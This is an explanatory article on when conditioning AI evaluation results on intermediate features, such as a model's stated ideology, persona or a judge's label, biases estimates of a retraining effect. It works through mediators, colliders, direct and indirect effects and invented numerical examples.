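# Conditioning AI Model Evaluations on Persona, Stated Ideology and Other Intermediate Features

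## What it means to condition an evaluation on a feature

To evaluate an AI model, an evaluator runs it on a set of prompts, and people or software score the responses. Many evaluations are meant to measure how a change, such as a new stage of training or an extra line in the prompt, affected the model's behaviour. Conditioning an evaluation on a feature means comparing results only among runs that share a value of that feature, such as those in which the model played a doctor or those in which it described itself as a conservative. Statisticians and social scientists have studied for decades when such a comparison still shows the effect of the change, and most of their vocabulary applies to AI models.

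Suppose a lab retrains its chat model and wants to know whether the new version handles politics worse than the old one. It puts the same political questions to both versions, and a grader marks each answer as one-sided or not. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) offers a usable definition of one-sidedness. One of its measures, "asymmetric coverage", applies when a subject has several legitimate viewpoints and an answer stresses one or omits others, although the user did not ask for a single side. Anthropic's *Election safeguards update* gives a plainer example, in which an answer defends one position at length and gives the opposing one a single sentence.

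The new version gives more one-sided answers. Every prompt in the test also asked the model to name its own political leaning before answering. When the lab compares only runs in which the model named the same leaning, the old and new versions are equally one-sided. The lab therefore reports both that retraining led to more one-sided answers overall and that it had no such effect among runs with the same stated leaning.

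The new version of a model can be more one-sided than the old one overall, even if the two don't differ among runs that state the same ideology. The overall comparison shows that replacing the old version with the new one makes answers to these questions more one-sided. The comparison within ideologies shows only that, once we know which ideology the model stated in a run, knowing the version doesn't help predict one-sidedness. Retraining could still be the cause. Perhaps it made the model declare itself a progressive far more often, and runs with that declaration tend to be one-sided in either version. Users would then get more one-sided answers because of the retraining, but the comparison within ideologies would leave out the change that produced them. *Causal Inference in Clinical Research* (Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues, 2026), a primer for medical researchers, separates prediction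 from causation in the same way. A smoker's yellow fingertips may help a dentist predict gum disease, but cleaning them wouldn't prevent it.

### Arms and the total effect

The *treatment*, a word from medical trials, is the thing whose effect an evaluation measures. In the lab's case it is the retraining. All the runs made under one version of the treatment form an *arm*, so the old model's runs make up one arm and the new model's runs the other. The *outcome* is the behaviour that the grader scores. The *total effect* of the treatment is then a subtraction:

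total effect = average outcome in the treated arm − average outcome in the untreated arm

If a one-sided answer counts as 1 and any other answer as 0, each average is the share of answers that are one-sided, and the total effect is in percentage points. Statisticians more often call this the "average treatment effect". The glossary in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) defines that term as the expected difference between a population in which every unit gets the treatment and the same population in which none does. According to the glossary, "treatment effect", unlike "uplift", carries no assumption about direction. The effect is called "total" because it includes every path by which the treatment reaches the outcome, including any path through the ideology the model states.

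Subtracting one arm's result from the other's gives the effect of the treatment only if the arms are alike in everything else. In a trial on people, each patient either receives the drug or does not, so investigators never see both outcomes for one person. They assign patients at random to make the groups alike on average. Evaluators of AI models can instead give the identical prompt to both versions, each starting from an empty conversation. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents each task once with a role in the prompt and once without, under the same constraints and scoring criteria. When the treatment is a form of training, the rest of the training has to stay the same too. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (Han, 2026) does this for some arms by changing only the text that the model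 learned to imitate. A lab that changes several things in one retraining can still compute a total effect, but it will be the effect of all the changes together.

### Four ways to condition

*Conditioning* covers four procedures that look quite different in an analysis script. One is filtering, which keeps only the runs with one value of the feature, as when the lab counts only runs in which the model called itself a progressive. Evaluators often filter without thinking of it as an analytic choice, for example by dropping refusals or excluding runs in which the model broke persona.

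In splitting, the analyst keeps all the runs but computes the difference between the arms separately for progressives, conservatives and runs with no stated leaning. In matching, the analyst pairs each run of the old model with a run of the new model that has the same stated ideology, then averages the differences within pairs.

Adding a control to a regression is the least transparent of the four. The analyst fits an equation such as

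outcome = a + b × arm + c × ideology

where "arm" is 0 for the old model and 1 for the new, and reads *b* as the effect of retraining with ideology held constant. All the runs go into the equation, which makes it look more complete than a filter. But *b* rests on differences between runs at the same ideology. If the equation has a separate term for each ideology, *b* is a weighted average of the very gaps that splitting would have shown.

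The mistakes also carry over from one method to another. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, show algebraically that for a feature with two values, the error from controlling for the feature is a weighted combination of the errors from selecting each value in turn. In the course notes for Boston University's *Causal Inference II*, the choice among regression, stratification (splitting) and matching is a matter of taste once the analyst has settled what to adjust for. A lab that conditioned on the wrong feature cannot fix the result by replacing its filter with a regression.

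### Where the feature sits among the causes

Whether the comparison within ideologies is misleading depends on what causes what. Researchers draw these causal relationships as arrows, where an arrow from A to B means that changing A would change B. The arrows are assumptions. As Bashir and colleagues stress, data alone cannot prove them, and researchers draw them so that others can see them and object.

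A *confounder* is a common cause of two things, which makes them go together although neither causes the other. Suppose the lab had skipped its fixed question set and used logs of real conversations, and suppose people with angry questions tended to choose the new version:

version used ← angry question → one-sided answer

The new version would look worse even if retraining had done nothing. Here conditioning is the remedy, because comparing angry questions with angry questions removes the distortion. Giving both versions the same questions does the job better still, since it removes the left-hand arrow altogether. It leaves other confounding in place, though. In either arm, an angry question may both provoke the model into naming an ideology and pull its answer to one side:

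stated ideology ← angry question → one-sided answer

A *mediator* is a feature that the treatment changes and that in turn changes the outcome. Retraining might make the model call itself a progressive more often, and once that declaration stands at the top of a reply, the rest of the reply may follow its lead:

retraining → stated ideology → one-sided answer

If we compare only runs with the same declaration, we block this path and exclude any part of the total effect that passes through the declaration.

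A *moderator* is a feature at whose different values the treatment has effects of different size. Retraining might add many one-sided answers about immigration and hardly any about pensions. In a diagram the arrow from a moderator points at another arrow:

topic → (retraining → one-sided answer)

Baron and Kenny (1986) wrote *The Moderator-Mediator Variable Distinction in Social Psychological Research* partly because psychologists kept confusing moderators with mediators, in one case within a single paragraph. On their account, a moderator specifies when an effect holds, while a mediator explains how or why it occurs. Another difference they describe matters more for evaluations. A moderator is a separate cause alongside the treatment, whereas a mediator is an effect of the treatment that then acts as a cause. Splitting results by a moderator is sound as long as the treatment could not have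 altered it, a condition Montgomery and colleagues insist on. The topic of a question meets this condition because the lab wrote the questions before either version of the model answered them.

A *collider* is a feature with two or more causes, and conditioning on it creates an association between them. Bashir and colleagues take their example from dentistry. Bacteria and a faulty immune response can each bring on gum disease. Among patients who have the disease, one with very clean teeth probably has the immune problem, so within that group the two causes go together in a way that neither produced. Stated ideology can be a collider too:

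retraining → stated ideology ← angry question

Suppose the new version states an ideology readily, while the old one does so only when provoked. If the lab keeps only the runs with a stated ideology, the old version's remaining questions will be angrier on average than the new version's, although both versions received the same list. The filter has made version correlate with anger, and anger affects the outcome. Elwert and Winship call this error endogenous selection bias in their 2014 paper of that name, a standard reference on colliders.

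Stated ideology can be both a mediator and a collider in one evaluation. In both roles here, retraining can change it, so it is a *post-treatment variable*, which is any feature that the treatment could have changed, whether or not anyone has shown that it did. The standard is strict because features that most people would take to be fixed can change. Montgomery and colleagues warn that an intervention can shift even party or racial identification when researchers measure it afterward.

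Whether a feature is pre-treatment or post-treatment usually depends on timing. *When AI Generates Covariates* (2026) provides a checklist for experiments whose background variables come from an AI system. One item is the "action time", the moment that separates information from before the treatment from information after it. If the treatment is a line in the prompt, the action time is when that line enters the conversation. Retraining happens before the first run begins, so everything the new model writes is post-treatment, including its opening words.

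Blackwell et al. describe a choice survey researchers face about when to ask respondents about themselves. If they ask before the treatment, respondents may see the treatment in a more political light. If they ask afterwards, the treatment may already have affected the answers. An evaluator who asks a retrained model about its politics at the start of a run faces both problems, because the answer comes after the retraining and stays in the conversation, where it can influence later responses.

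### What "ideology" refers to

Evaluators use the word "ideology" for at least four different things, and retraining can change only some of them.

Persona can mean a role that the evaluator assigns to the model. *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), a test of environmental attitudes, assigns roles with prompts of the form "You are a/n [identity]", where the identity might be a chief financial officer or an environmental campaigner. Retraining the model cannot change the role, because the evaluator sends the same words before and after. Retraining can change how convincingly the model plays the role, so a score for that performance is a post-treatment variable even though the role is not.

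The feature can also be a view that the user states. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) compared "I am" prompts with "You are" prompts, using the former to test for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with what the user seems to believe. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) vary separately whether the user carries a political label and whether the user argues for an opinion. In the same design, they assign some models a persona and test whether it changes how strongly the user's signals influence the model, which makes the persona a moderator in the strict sense. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) distinguishes users who declare an ideology from users who give only weaker cues, such as their race, gender, age or education, from which a model might guess one.

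Retraining a model cannot change a user's view that the evaluator scripted, but it can change what a simulated user says. In the benchmark by Ji and colleagues, a second model plays the user over three to five turns and is given the conversation so far, so its later messages depend on the replies it has received. A political opinion in the simulated user's third turn is therefore post-treatment. For this reason, Ji and colleagues do not interpret differences in later turns as causal effects with the conversation history held fixed.

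In the lab's case, ideology meant a view that the model states, whether somebody asked for it or the model volunteered it. OpenAI scores volunteered views as "personal political expression", meaning that the model presents political opinions as its own instead of attributing them to others. Retraining can change what a model states.

Finally, ideology can mean a label that a judge, usually another language model, gives an answer by placing it on a scale. Fu and colleagues average the scores of three judge models, from −10 for extreme left to +10 for extreme right. A model that never claims a political position can still receive such a label. Retraining can change the label by changing the text, but the judge may be responding to a new writing style when the political content is the same. Fu and colleagues have to assume that any bias in their judges stays roughly stable across conditions.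 The problem is worse when the judge infers ideology from the same answer that the grader scores for one-sidedness. An answer that argues only the progressive case will get a progressive label for that reason, so holding the label fixed largely holds the outcome fixed too.

So far, the treatment has been retraining. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) instead keeps the questions and response options the same and varies only the asker's stated identity, so the user's ideology is the treatment.

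The lab found a rise overall but no change "among runs with the same ideology". This was possible only because the mix of stated ideologies differed between the two versions. If the lab had instead assigned the ideologies, using the same mix for both versions, the overall difference would have been a weighted average of the differences within each ideology, so no change within any ideology would have meant no change overall.

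## How conditioning can hide or invent an effect

In the lab's test, every prompt asked the model to name its political leaning. In the two worked examples here, the prompts don't ask, and the lab records only whether the model volunteers an ideology in its answer, which makes the arithmetic easier to follow. Both examples and their rates are invented. Each arm runs the same 1,000 prompts, once each.

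### Example 1: a real effect that disappears

Suppose a model states an ideology in 20% of runs before retraining and 70% after. In both versions, 60% of the runs with a stated ideology are one-sided, compared with 10% of the runs without one.

| Invented example 1 | Old model: one-sided / all runs | Retrained model: one-sided / all runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| States an ideology | 120 / 200 = 60% | 420 / 700 = 60% | 0 |
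| States none | 80 / 800 = 10% | 30 / 300 = 10% | 0 |
| All runs | 200 / 1,000 = 20% | 450 / 1,000 = 45% | +25 points |

The total effect is 25 points, but the difference within each group is zero. Retraining moved 500 runs from a group where 10% of answers are one-sided to a group where 60% are. That adds 500 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 250 one-sided answers, which is the entire increase. Comparisons within each group miss this increase because it comes from runs moving between groups.

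Epidemiologists call this mistake overadjustment bias. *Overadjustment bias and unnecessary adjustment in epidemiologic studies* (2009) defines it as controlling for an intermediate variable on the causal path, or for a "descending proxy" of one, meaning something further downstream that reflects it. A judge's ideology label can be such a proxy, so a lab that filters by it can lose part of the effect even if it ignores the model's own declaration.

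### Direct and indirect effects

The lab asked a different question, but the two zeros in Example 1 are informative about the *direct effect*, the part of the total effect that does not pass through a named intermediate feature. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) distinguishes two versions of the direct effect and defines a corresponding indirect effect.

Y(a, m) is the outcome a run would have in arm a if the feature had the value m. The value of a is 0 for the old model and 1 for the retrained one, and m is 1 if the model states an ideology and 0 if it doesn't. M(a) is the value the feature would take on its own in arm a, and E is an average over runs.

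The *controlled direct effect* is the effect of retraining when somebody fixes the feature at the same value in every run of both arms:

CDE(m) = E[Y(1, m)] − E[Y(0, m)]

The *natural direct effect* is the effect of switching to the retrained model while each run keeps whatever statement, or silence, the old model would have produced:

NDE = E[Y(1, M(0))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

For the *natural indirect effect*, the old model stays in place, but each run gets the statement or silence that the retrained model would have produced:

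NIE = E[Y(0, M(1))] − E[Y(0, M(0))]

The controlled and natural direct effects can differ. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, which works for that patient only in combination with aspirin. If we hold aspirin at the level the patient would take without the drug, which is none, the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is zero. If a doctor gives the patient aspirin in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. In the lab's case, the controlled effect would predict what retraining does under a system prompt that successfully forbids all political self-description. The natural effect would predict what retraining does if the lab could repair it so that it no longer changed the circumstances in which the model describes itself politically.

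Both natural effects involve a combination that never occurs in an ordinary run, such as the retrained model with the old model's statements. Pearl shows that an analyst can still calculate them from observed rates if nothing confounds the three relationships among treatment, feature and outcome. Then

NDE = sum over m of [E(Y | 1, m) − E(Y | 0, m)] × P(m | 0)

NIE = sum over m of E(Y | 0, m) × [P(m | 1) − P(m | 0)]

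where E(Y | a, m) is the average outcome among runs in arm a with the value m, and P(m | a) is the share of runs in arm a that have that value. Since Example 1 is invented, we can stipulate that the condition holds:

CDE(1) = 0.60 − 0.60 = 0

CDE(0) = 0.10 − 0.10 = 0

NDE = 0 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.8 = 0

NIE = 0.60 × (0.7 − 0.2) + 0.10 × (0.3 − 0.8) = 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25

All 25 points pass through the stated ideology, so the lab could truthfully report that retraining had no direct effect on one-sidedness, but not that it had no effect.

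### Paths that cancel

A pooled figure can also hide an effect. Pearl uses an example that the philosopher Germund Hesslow published in 1976. A birth-control pill may cause thrombosis, but it also prevents pregnancy, and pregnancy raises the risk of thrombosis. If the two effects are about equally strong, women on the pill will have roughly as much thrombosis as other women, even though the pill is harming some of them. The total effect also depends on how many of the women would otherwise have become pregnant, which varies with marital status and many other factors. Pearl wants the direct effect because it is a biological relationship that should hold across populations.

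This pattern appears in ordinary research. In *Parents and Children During the COVID-19 Lockdown*, the direct path between one measure of the parents and one of their children was −0.18 and the indirect path was 0.20, leaving a total of 0.02. Researchers can also be too quick to explain a null total effect by cancellation. *The complex relationship between the digital divide, social capital, and mental health* attributes the lack of a significant total effect among older adults to opposing paths, but the direct paths from physical access and from usage had p-values of 0.055 and 0.085, which is weak evidence that there was a direct effect to cancel.

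Two effects of retraining can cancel in the overall rate, as a variant of Example 1 shows. Suppose retraining also taught the model to give both sides, so that the retrained model is one-sided in 26% of runs with a stated ideology (down from 60%) and in 6% of the others (down from 10%). As in Example 1, it states an ideology in 70% of runs, up from 20%. Its overall rate is 0.7 × 26% + 0.3 × 6% = 20%, the same as the old model's. Retraining made answers more balanced, but it also made the model state an ideology more often, which made answers more one-sided again. The lab would want to know this, because retraining that had only the first effect would lower the rate to 0.2 × 26% + 0.8 × 6% = 10%.

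The formulas give a natural direct effect of −10 points and a natural indirect effect of +25, which don't sum to the total effect of zero. Pearl proves that the two always sum to the total in linear models, but not in general. Here the direct effect is much stronger in runs with a stated ideology (−34 points) than in the rest (−4 points), and the retrained model has far more such runs. In general, the total equals the indirect effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change, from the retrained model back to the old one. With the retrained model's mix of statements, that reverse effect is 0.7 × 34 + 0.3 × 4 = 25 points, so the total is 25 − 25 = 0. An analyst who estimated the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total would get +10 instead of +25.

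### Example 2: an effect that never happened

So far, we have assumed that nothing confounds the stated ideology with the outcome. If something does, conditioning can do worse than leave out part of an effect. For linear models, *A Unified Graphical Criterion for Characterizing the Causal Interpretation of Partial Regression* (2025) separates the bias that comes from blocking a mediated path from the "unintended" bias that comes from other mechanisms. Example 1 contained only bias from blocking a mediated path, and Example 2 contains only unintended bias.

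Half the prompts are now provocative and half are mild, but nobody records which is which. The old and retrained models both give one-sided answers to 80% of provocative prompts and 20% of mild ones, whether or not they state an ideology. Each model's overall rate is therefore 50%, and the total effect of retraining is zero. Retraining changes only how often the model states an ideology. The old model states one on 50% of provocative prompts and 10% of mild ones, while the retrained model does so on 90% and 70%.

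| Invented example 2 | Provocative prompts | Mild prompts | One-sided answers | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, states an ideology | 250 | 50 | 200 + 10 = 210 | 210 / 300 = 70% |
| Retrained, states an ideology | 450 | 350 | 360 + 70 = 430 | 430 / 800 ≈ 54% |
| Old model, states none | 250 | 450 | 200 + 90 = 290 | 290 / 700 ≈ 41% |
| Retrained, states none | 50 | 150 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 70 / 200 = 35% |
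| Old model, all runs | 500 | 500 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 50% |
| Retrained, all runs | 500 | 500 | 400 + 100 = 500 | 50% |

Retraining appears to reduce one-sidedness by 16 points among runs with a stated ideology and by 6 points among the rest. A regression that controls for stated ideology would put the effect at about −12 points. Because the two subgroup results and the regression agree, a lab could easily announce that retraining made the model more even-handed "whether or not it states an ideology".

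The rate in each row is 20% plus 60 points times the row's share of provocative prompts. Among runs with a stated ideology, that share drops from 83% in the old arm to 56% in the retrained arm, and 60 × 0.27 gives the 16-point difference. Among the other runs, it drops from 36% to 25%, which gives the 6-point difference. Montgomery and colleagues derive the same relationship algebraically. In their model, the error from selecting on a feature equals the strength of the unrecorded cause times its imbalance between the arms.

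The provocative share can fall in both groups even though it is half in both arms. Sorting the prompts by what *both* versions do with them shows how, if we assume that the retrained model states an ideology on every prompt where the old one did.

| Who states an ideology on the prompt | Prompts | Provocative | One-sided rate in either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 300 | 250 (83%) | 70% |
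| Only the retrained model | 500 | 200 (40%) | 44% |
| Neither version | 200 | 50 (25%) | 35% |

Retraining moves the 500 prompts in the middle row from "states none" to "states an ideology". This lowers the average rate in both groups, because the 500 prompts are less provocative than the 300 already in "states an ideology" and more provocative than the 200 left in "states none". The rate for each row of prompts is the same before and after retraining.

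Frangakis and Rubin (2002), in *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference*, introduced this way of sorting cases by the values the feature would take under each treatment. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) uses it to explain why a comparison at one observed value of the feature generally has no causal meaning unless the treatment leaves the feature unchanged. Its example is a treatment that saves weak patients who would otherwise have died. Survivors in the treated group are then weaker on average than survivors in the control group, so comparing survivors makes the treatment look worse than it is. Han raises the same objection to bias scores computed only over the questions a model answered, since the two arms are then no longer scored on the same questions.

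Checking that the feature occurs equally often in each arm does not prevent this error. Suppose the retrained model instead stated an ideology on 10% of provocative prompts and 50% of mild ones. It would do so in 30% of runs overall, as often as the old model. But runs with a stated ideology would now come mostly from mild prompts, so their one-sided rate would fall from 70% to 30%. The rate among the other runs would rise from 41% to 59%. Both the sign and size of the error depend on which prompts trigger the feature. Nguyen, Dafoe and Ogburn (2016), in *The magnitude and direction of collider bias for binary variables*, analyze that dependence for yes/no variables like these.

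The lab also cannot treat the conditional figures as direct effects. In Example 2, neither the stated ideology nor retraining influences the outcome, so every direct and indirect effect is zero. But putting the observed rates into the formulas from Example 1 gives a natural direct effect of about −9 points and a natural indirect effect of about +14. The formulas are valid only if nothing confounds the feature with the outcome, and here the unrecorded provocation does. If the lab had recorded which prompts were provocative, it could have compared results separately for provocative and non-provocative prompts and found no difference in either group (80% against 80% and 20% against 20%). A lab can also estimate a direct effect by running experiments that set the feature directly.

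### An old warning and how often researchers ignore it

Writers usually cite Rosenbaum (1984), *The Consequences of Adjustment for a Concomitant Variable*, for the warning, though *A First Course in Causal Inference* traces the rule of thumb to the statistician William Cochran in 1957. Jiang, Yang and Ding (2022) credit Rosenbaum with the condition under which the comparison would be valid, which is that the feature must be as good as random within each arm, given the recorded background variables. Example 2 fails this condition because, in both arms, provocative prompts draw out a statement more often than mild ones do.

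Rosenbaum thought no single rule about adjusting for post-treatment variables would suit observational studies, in which nobody assigns the treatment, because leaving such a variable out can also bias the result. He allowed that adjustment may be advisable in two cases. In the first, the variable stands in for an important background variable that nobody measured, as when test scores from the second year of high school stand in for scores from before high school. In the second, the groups differ greatly on a variable that the treatment was not expected to change much. In both cases, he wanted analysts to check how far their conclusions depend on what they assume about the treatment's effect on that variable. The first exception might be useful to an evaluator who works from logs of real conversations. An evaluator who gives both versions the same prompts has much less reason to adjust, because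 the arms were alike to begin with.

Montgomery and colleagues checked whether political scientists had followed the advice in experiments, where it is easiest to follow, by reviewing all 75 articles with experiments that three leading journals published from 2012 to 2014. In 35 of them (46.7%), the researchers had conditioned on something the treatment could have affected: 16 controlled for such a variable, 11 dropped cases because of one, and 8 did both. In nine articles, the article's own analysis showed that the treatment had affected the variable. Conditioning this way put the 35 articles at risk of false findings, but did not necessarily make their findings false. One of them dropped seven of 248 subjects for not following instructions, and Montgomery and colleagues doubt that including those subjects would change the results much.

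Montgomery and colleagues' own experiment shows how large the distortion can get. They gave online participants a short biography of Allison Eid, then a justice on the Colorado Supreme Court. The treatment group's version also said that Donald Trump had named her as a possible nominee to the US Supreme Court. Participants then rated, on a four-point scale, how likely they would be to vote to keep her in office, and placed her on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. The researchers could then compute each participant's ideological distance from Eid by comparing this post-treatment placement with the participant's own ideology, which they had asked about before the treatment.

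| Analysis | Estimated effect of the endorsement | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −0.214 | 1,182 |
| Controlling for ideological distance | −0.057 (not significant) | 1,178 |
| Only those within one point of Eid | +0.257 | 504 |
| Only those further away | −0.460 | 674 |

The endorsement lowered support for Eid in a sample that leaned Democratic, but it seems to have raised support among people who felt close to her. The explanation is the same as in Example 2. News of the endorsement moved Eid's perceived position from 3.8 to 4.8 on the scale, so different people were close to her in each arm. Their own average ideology was 3.7 in the control group and 4.6 in the treatment group. The positive estimate therefore compares people slightly right of centre who had heard about Trump's endorsement with people slightly left of centre who hadn't.

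The reanalyses of other researchers' data give less dramatic results. Dickson, Gordon and Huber (2015) ran a laboratory game in which citizens could help or hinder an authority that punished people for not contributing to a common pot. They excluded groups in which the authority had punished a contributor, and some of their models controlled for behaviour in earlier rounds. The treatments could have affected both the punishments and the earlier behaviour. Without the exclusion or the controls, Montgomery and colleagues found one clear effect out of four: paying the authority out of the penalties it collected reduced citizens' help by 1.055 when citizens had full information. With both the exclusion and the controls, that effect shrank to −0.790 but was still clear. A second effect, of limiting information when the authority drew a salary, went from −0.575, which was not significant, to −0.719,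 which was significant at the 5% level. This estimate changed by only 0.14, so the main difference is that it crossed the significance threshold.

Montgomery and colleagues deliberately introduced this mistake into an analysis of Broockman and Butler (2015), which had avoided it. In the original field experiment, legislators sent letters explaining a policy position to constituents who disagreed with it, which raised the legislators' approval by 0.135 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only 55% of the people in the treatment group later recalled getting a letter. Dropping the treated people who didn't recall one, as an analyst might do to study only those who received the treatment, raises the estimate to 0.232. But the people who remembered a letter had already liked their legislator more. The treatment and control groups did not differ significantly in prior approval before the exclusion, but they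 did afterwards (0.56 against 0.17). An evaluator makes the same mistake by giving the model a persona in only one arm and then discarding the runs in which it broke character.

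## Planning the evaluation and deciding what to condition on

An evaluator can prevent most of these errors before the first run by stating the question, identifying the features that the treatment could change, drawing a causal diagram, and calculating how many runs each comparison needs. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a draft guide that proposes much the same order, from objectives to analysis.

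### Stating the question

The *estimand* is the exact quantity an evaluation is meant to measure, and evaluators should define it before choosing a method. They should state it in terms a decision-maker would recognise, such as "How much more often will users get a one-sided answer to a political question after the update?" A goal like "measure the effect of retraining on bias" is too vague, because it could mean the total effect, a direct effect or the difference among self-declared progressives. Binette and Reiter (2024), in *AI/ML Evaluations Using an Estimands Framework*, give examples of common evaluation methods that can rank competing models in the wrong order. Drawing on guidelines for clinical trials, they recommend defining the estimand first.

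The ICH E9(R1) guideline breaks an estimand into five parts, which Zhang (2026), in *What Does a Skill Actually Do?*, applies to AI agents. In the lab's question, the population is the political questions users ask, with the test prompts standing in for them. The treatment is replacing the old version with the new one. The outcome is whether the grader marks an answer as one-sided, and the summary is the difference between the two versions' rates. The fifth part is the handling of "intercurrent events", which happen after the treatment begins and complicate the outcome. Zhang's examples include an agent that loads a skill (a reusable written procedure) and then ignores it, and one that runs out of tokens. A chat model might refuse, or drop its persona halfway through.

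If the analysis script drops refusals, the lab measures how often users will get a one-sided answer when the model answers, rather than how often they will get one overall. Counting a refusal as "not one-sided" keeps every run and preserves the overall measure, since a user who gets a refusal hasn't received a one-sided answer. A lab that also worries about refusals can report them separately.

The lab also has to decide which population of questions its result describes. NIST's *New Report* distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the exact questions in a test, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the choice of test questions adds uncertainty to the generalized estimate. The lab's sentence is about what users ask, so it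 needs the wider margin of error for generalized accuracy.

### Marking what the treatment could change

Next, the evaluator lists every feature that anyone might use to filter, split, match or control the results, including the exclusions in the cleaning script, and considers whether the treatment could have changed each one. Each feature needs an exact definition. Zhang notes that "retrieval" can mean that an agent asked for a skill, that the search returned one, or that the skill's text entered the context, and each definition gives a different set of runs. Similarly, "stating an ideology" can mean that the model states it in its reasoning, in its opening line or anywhere in the reply.

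Whether an evaluator can safely condition on a feature depends on the treatment as well as the feature. Suppose the treatment is a line that the evaluator inserts before the third turn, rather than retraining, and both arms continue from the same recorded conversation. Any ideology the model stated in its first reply then came before the treatment, so the evaluator can safely split the results by it.

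Features that exist in only one arm are especially easy to misread. Zhang discusses a study by Cho and Park of agents with access to a library of skills. Runs in which the agent retrieved a skill succeeded more often than runs in which it didn't. Yet on the tasks where it retrieved one, the agent did worse than on the same tasks with the library switched off. The higher success rate probably arose because the agent retrieved skills mainly on tasks it found easier anyway, and Cho and Park did find a substantial difference in difficulty. Zhang adds that even the comparison on the same tasks does not isolate the effect of retrieving a skill, because whatever chance event led the agent to retrieve one in a given run may also have affected whether that run succeeded.

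### Drawing the graph

The evaluator then draws a graph of the treatment, the outcome and the listed features, with an arrow wherever one might affect another. For each pair, it helps to ask what could cause both, and to add that cause even if nobody records it. In the lab's case, the graph needs "provocative prompt", with arrows to stated ideology and one-sidedness.

Whether to condition on a feature depends on the *paths* between treatment and outcome. A path is any route along the arrows, regardless of their direction. A causal path follows the arrows forward from treatment to outcome. A *back-door path* starts with an arrow pointing into the treatment, and it can make the treatment and outcome correlate for reasons other than the treatment's effect. Conditioning on a mediator or a confounder blocks the path it lies on, but conditioning on a collider, or on anything the collider causes,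 opens a path that was blocked.

Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2024), in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, use these rules to decide which variables belong in a regression. Their main test is Pearl's *back-door criterion*. A set of features Z meets it if

1. the treatment does not cause any feature in Z, directly or indirectly, and
2. Z blocks every path that has an arrow into the treatment.

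If Z passes, an analyst can compute what would happen under treatment x from ordinary observed averages:

E[Y | do(x)] = sum over z of E[Y | x, z] × P(z)

Here do(x) means that somebody sets the treatment to x, rather than just observing that it is x. P(z) is the share of runs with the value z across both arms combined. Both arms must use the same weights, or a difference in their mix of runs will affect the comparison.

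When both versions get the same prompts, the graph has no arrow into the treatment and therefore no back-door path. The empty set then satisfies the back-door criterion, so the lab can estimate the total effect without conditioning on anything.

Comparisons based on logs of real use can be confounded. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder queries to a larger model. The larger model might then appear to perform worse only because it received harder queries. Conditioning on difficulty closes this back-door path, provided the logs record difficulty. *RAW* (2026) estimates the effects of refusals in deployed models, adjusting for the recorded content of prompts. It explicitly assumes that this adjustment is enough, which the data cannot test. A strong cause of refusals that the adjustment missed could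 even reverse the sign of an estimate.

The graph should also include the judge. Frauen and colleagues consider an evaluation that relies entirely on a judge model with a bias toward long responses. If the treatment changes response length, collecting more of the judge's scores makes the biased estimate more precise but doesn't recover the treatment's effect on users. The evaluator would need some unbiased human labels to estimate that effect.

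### Good, bad and neutral controls

Cinelli and colleagues work through 18 small graphs and label a control "good" if it reduces bias, "bad" if it adds bias and "neutral" if it does neither. The table applies their cases to an evaluation that estimates the total effect of retraining by sending the same prompts to an old and a retrained model.

| Feature | Could retraining change it? | Case | What to do |
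|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt topic | No | Neutral: it affects only the outcome | Control for it or split by it if useful |
| Assigned persona | No, if both arms get the same instructions | Neutral, for the same reason | Control for it or split by it if useful |
| Stated ideology | Yes | Bad: a mediator, and a collider if prompts also provoke it | Leave it out |
| Response length | Yes | Bad: a possible mediator or collider | Leave it out |
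| Judge's ideology label | Yes | Bad: an effect of the mediator or of the outcome | Leave it out |

Neutral controls can still be worth having. If topic strongly affects how often answers are one-sided, controlling for it removes variation that has nothing to do with retraining and narrows the margin of error. When several sets of controls are valid, Cinelli and colleagues prefer features close to the outcome over features close to the treatment. Controlling for a feature that affects only which treatment a run receives tends to make the estimate less precise.

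Controlling for the judge's label can hide most of an effect, because the label is a downstream proxy for stated ideology. Cinelli and colleagues give a formula for linear models in which the whole effect runs through one mediator. If the arm has a correlation of 0.5 with stated ideology, and stated ideology has a correlation of 0.9 with the judge's label, controlling for the label leaves only 24% of the true effect, even though the label itself does not affect the answer.

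The birth-weight paradox is a well-known example of a collider. Babies of smokers die more often than babies of non-smokers, but among babies with low birth weight the pattern reverses. A plausible reason is that low weight in a non-smoker's baby must have another cause, such as malnutrition or a birth defect, which may be more dangerous than smoking. Smoking looks protective only because the comparison group has changed. The second invented example has the same structure.

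If the judge infers the label from the one-sidedness itself, the label is an effect of the outcome, and controlling for it biases the estimated size of retraining's effect. The comparison can still test whether retraining affects one-sidedness at all, because controlling for the label does not create an effect where there is none. This no longer holds if retraining also changes the label by another route, such as writing style.

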